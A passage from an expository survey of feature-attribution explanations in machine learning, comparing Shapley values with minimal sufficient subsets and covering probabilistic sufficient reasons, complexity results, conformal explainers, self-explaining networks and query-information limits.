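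| Order of adding the words | Change from "very" | Change from "good" | Change from "nice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| good, very, nice | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| good, nice, very | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| nice, very, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| nice, good, very | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.117 | 0.417 | 0.367 |

The minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}, since no smaller set of words gives a score of 0.9. "Nice" has about three times the Shapley value of "very" but isn't in the subset. Both explanations are correct by their own definitions. The subset contains the words that produced this score, while the Shapley values also reflect the score "nice" would have produced if "very" or "good" had been missing.

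The subset also depends on what it has to preserve. If the score only has to stay above 0.65, {"nice"} is a second minimal subset. If it only has to stay above 0.55, the minimal subsets are {"nice"} and {"good"}, so "very" no longer appears.

Shapley values and minimal subsets can each show something the other doesn't. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", one model gives a score of 0.7, with Shapley values of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A second model that just added these two values would have the same Shapley values, but it would need both words to reach 0.7. The minimal subset distinguishes the two models, since it is {"nice"} for the first and {"nice", "good"} for the second.

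Removing words can distort both kinds. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models scores only the smell of a beer and links each opinion word to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the model uses only "peculiar". But if "Tastes" is missing, it links "horrible" to the smell, so "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". The minimal subset, by contrast, is correctly {"peculiar", "smell"}.

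The subsets fail in a similar way for a model that scores only taste. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the first "amazing" describes the taste. But "Tastes" and the second "amazing" also form a minimal sufficient subset, because the model links the second "amazing" to the taste once the words between them are removed. So some subsets on a long list may be artifacts of removing words rather than alternative reasons for the original prediction.

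### What a list of features leaves out

A subset doesn't show the direction of each feature's effect. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use the example of a bank's model that sets a customer's loan rate at 8%. A subset explanation might list two features, the customer's debt relative to income and length of credit history. The customer can't tell from this list that low debt reduced the rate by 3 points and the short credit history raised it by 11.

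Koriche and colleagues therefore give each listed feature a weight. They code a condition as +1 if the customer meets it and −1 if not, and require the weighted sum to equal the model's output exactly. Here the weights are −0.03 for "debt at most 30% of income", which the customer meets, and −0.11 for "credit history of at least 10 years", which the customer doesn't. The sum is −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08.

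But these weights don't reliably show what would happen at other values. If the customer had a long credit history, the same formula would give −0.03 − 0.11 = −0.14, a loan rate of −14%. The example has no constant term, and adding one would count towards the limit of two features. The weights account for this customer's rate, but finding the rate with a longer credit history requires running the model again.

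A plain subset provides even less information about other values. A cardiologist given only "readings 98 to 122" can't tell whether the heartbeat would still count as premature if the spike were 10% lower. The rules that Mozolewski and colleagues build include a range for each reading, but a range alone doesn't establish what happens outside it.

A subset also leaves out how the features combine, including when they cancel out. Camburu and colleagues describe a third model that adds up scores for different aspects of a beer and limits the total to between −1 and 1. For a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the sum is 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, although the model used all three aspects. The Shapley values include the smell and the taste, but they don't make the cancellation obvious either.

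### For most inputs or for every input

A bottleneck subset is sufficient on average over many inputs from a chosen distribution. Logicians use a different version, called a formal sufficient reason, which must be sufficient for one particular input no matter how its other features are filled in.

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows how many extra features this certainty can require. Its example model has 1,000 features, each 0 or 1. The first has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1, and the model returns "yes" if the weighted sum is at least 1,250. For an input of all ones, every formal sufficient reason includes the first feature and at least 250 others. But if the other 999 features are fair coin flips, they add up to about 500 on average, and fixing the first feature alone preserves "yes" with a probability above 0.999999.

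A bottleneck method would also choose the first feature under this distribution, because the output almost always equals it. This result depends on the coins being fair, whereas the 251-feature explanation holds under any distribution. If each of the other features were 1 only 10% of the time, their sum would average about 100, and the first feature alone would almost never be enough.

Probabilistic sufficient reasons are a compromise that has to preserve the class only with at least a chosen probability δ. In another example from Koriche and colleagues, guaranteeing a loan approval requires six conditions on the applicant. Two of them, high income and low debt, are enough if the user accepts that 2% of the applicants who meet both get a different decision. The 2% applies to this specific explanation, unlike a bottleneck method's average, in which good subsets for other applicants can offset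 a poor one for this applicant.

### What the guarantees cost to compute

Subercaseaux and colleagues collect the known results on how hard it is to find the smallest subset of each kind:

| Classifier | Smallest subset that guarantees the class | Smallest subset that preserves it with probability δ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Easy | Hard to find exactly |
| Decision tree | NP-hard | NP-hard, and hard even to approximate |
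| Neural network | Harder than NP | Harder than NP, and hard even to approximate |

"Harder than NP" means that even checking a proposed subset is hard. The check has to rule out every completion that would change the class if the subset must guarantee it, or count the completions that preserve the class if the subset must only preserve it with a given probability.

The probabilistic version gives smaller subsets but can be harder to compute. For a decision tree, you can easily find a formal sufficient reason with nothing superfluous by removing features one at a time for as long as the guarantee holds. This works because adding features to a subset never breaks the guarantee, whereas it can lower the probability of preserving the class. In one of Subercaseaux and colleagues' linear examples, the first feature alone preserves the class with probability 1/2, but the first two together preserve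 it with probability 3/8, because the second feature's value counts against the class. For δ below 1, unless P = NP, no efficient method can find even a subset with nothing superfluous for every decision tree.

They also contribute an efficient method for linear models. It accepts a subset that is the smallest for some probability within a small margin of δ, on the grounds that a bank customer won't care whether an explanation holds for 95% or 94.9997% of similar applicants. The method adds features in order of how strongly they support the class and estimates the probability from random completions. This estimate takes little computation for any classifier, because about 26,500 completions are enough to get within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many features there are. For networks and trees, the main remaining difficulty is the number of candidate subsets.

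Combining even a few simple models makes the problem hard again. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the smallest formal sufficient reason is intractable even for two linear models that vote together. With small groups of decision trees, one can efficiently compute several other kinds of explanation, but not the smallest sufficient reason.

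Two results from 2026 extend this work. Koriche and colleagues show that weighted explanations, like the one for the loan rate, are as hard to optimise for neural networks as probabilistic subsets. They therefore minimise something easier, the error of the weighted sum on inputs near the original, and prove that this limits the error they want to reduce. In their experiments, the resulting explanations had a lower error of the second kind than LIME's.

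In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for one subset that works well on average over all inputs. This is easier than explaining a single input, and their method finds a nearly optimal subset in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. But the running time includes the factor (ck/ε)ᵏ, where k is the size of the subset, c the largest number of values a feature can take and ε the permitted error. For a subset of five yes-or-no features and an error of 0.1, that factor is ten billion. The method also assumes that the features are independent, which neighbouring sensor readings are not, and it doesn't give a separate explanation for each input.

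### Calibrating a threshold

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) adds a statistical guarantee to existing attribution scores. The method draws on conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set an error rate for new ones. For each image in a calibration set, it finds the highest score threshold at which the classifier still predicts the original class when only the pixels above the threshold are kept and a fixed baseline replaces the rest. It then chooses a threshold that about 95% of these values meet or exceed and applies it to new images.

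If new images come from the same distribution, the subset for a new image should include all the pixels above that image's own threshold about 95% of the time. But the subset usually includes other pixels too, and those could change the class. In Kelly and Chockler's example, restoring a few pixels changed the class from ladybug to newt. The guarantee therefore covers whether the subset includes a sufficient one, but doesn't strictly cover the class of the larger subset the user sees. It also applies only to the chosen baseline, and nobody can tell which images are among the 5%.

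Alkhatib and Lowry tested five scoring methods on six image data sets. FastSHAP, which trains a network to predict Shapley values, generally needed the smallest regions, and Kernel SHAP needed much larger ones. Selecting whole patches of similar neighbouring pixels, rather than single pixels, gave smaller regions at high confidence levels and brought the share of images that kept their class closer to the chosen level.

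### Training a network to explain itself briefly

Bassan, Eliav and Gur's self-explaining network outputs a subset with each prediction. They compared it with Carter and colleagues' method and with Anchors, which extends a rule until it holds for enough sampled inputs. "Kept" is the share of images whose predicted class stayed the same when an attack altered the pixels outside the subset.

| Images | Self-explaining network: size / kept (%) | Carter and colleagues: size / kept (%) | Anchors: size / kept (%) |
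|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.4 / 99.3 | 2.4 / 98.1 | 9.0 / 97.5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 13.0 / 90.4 | 0.9 / 84.6 | 20.9 / 86.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.5 / 80.9 | 0.2 / 77.3 | 20.3 / 88.9 |

The self-explaining network produces an explanation in well under a millisecond, while Carter and colleagues' method takes over four minutes for an ImageNet photograph. Making the network self-explaining lowered its accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on CIFAR-10 but raised it slightly on the digits. The other two methods explained ordinary networks, so the table compares explanations of different classifiers.

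The small sizes are less impressive because the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the digit remains clearly visible after such changes. A network that withstood all of them would need no fixed pixels. Surviving an attack also doesn't prove that the fixed pixels are enough, because a stronger attack might succeed.

A second version for digits replaced the pixels outside the subset with random values. About five of 784 pixels then preserved the class for 99.1% of images. That is surprisingly few for telling ten digits apart, but the classifier trains together with its own selections, so it could learn to recognise the digit from the positions of the pixels it kept, as L2X's predictor does. With zeros instead of random values, the subsets grew to 24% of the image.

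On text, when random words replaced the rest of the input, the subsets covered 50% of a film review and 54% of the input in a test of logical inference between sentences. On digits, Bassan, Eliav and Gur found that subset size drifts to 50% when the size penalty is close to zero, because of the random starting values and the threshold of 0.5. The penalty may therefore have had little effect on the text subsets.

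### How much masked queries can reveal

*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats the masked queries of methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the set of features that matter, and the number of bits needed to identify k of d features is log₂ of the number of possible sets. Identifying five of 288 readings in a heart trace takes about 34 bits. If each query returned only "premature" or "normal", it would provide at most one bit, so at least 34 queries would be needed. A query that returns a precise score can provide more than one bit.

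Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if the message contains more bits per query than a query can provide, the probability of error approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. This applies to every method, regardless of its computing power or how it chooses its masks. They simulated a case in which two of 12 features mattered. An exhaustive search succeeded with close to the theoretical minimum number of queries, a regression like LIME's needed more, and one like Kernel SHAP's needed the most.

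They then used a photograph of an astronaut and an artificial model that summed the brightness of the face and added some noise. With 300 queries, the explanation identified the face when the image was divided into few patches, but it got worse as the number of patches approached 300. This experiment is weaker evidence for the limit than the proof is, because it used linear regression, which works poorly when there are as many unknowns as queries. According to their formula, a method that looks for only a few patches should need far fewer queries.

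The limit also applies to a different task from finding a sufficient subset. It assumes that the output is roughly a weighted sum of a few features, so exactly one set is correct. If thousands of subsets are sufficient, a method only has to find one of them, and it can check a candidate with a single query, given a fixed way of filling in the rest of the input. A trained selector also starts with knowledge from other inputs, whereas the calculation behind the limit treats every set as equally likely.

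### Do subsets help people predict a classifier?

The case for short explanations rests partly on psychology. Koriche and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five interacting variables. These limits are a reason to avoid an explanation with 251 features, but they don't show that people understand a classifier better after seeing an explanation with five.

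A direct test would show one group of people some predictions with their subsets, show a second group the same predictions without the subsets, and ask both groups what the classifier will do with new or altered inputs. The human tests of L2X, VIBI and REAL-X instead asked people to judge the reviews or the selections themselves.

Carter and colleagues provide indirect evidence that predicting a classifier from its subsets could be difficult. In some beer reviews, people had marked the sentences that described the aroma. When the network received only those sentences, its score often fell well below the original, so sentences that seem sufficient to a person may not be enough for the network.

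Camburu and colleagues mention a study by Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP. Lundberg and Lee told participants about three people who earn money according to the highest score any of them achieves. The scores were 5, 4 and 0. All participants divided the credit as 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values, although the person who scored 5 would have earned the same money alone and is therefore a sufficient subset. But Lundberg and Lee asked how to share credit, which is the problem Shapley values were designed to solve. Camburu and colleagues also note that they report neither the number of participants nor the instructions participants received.
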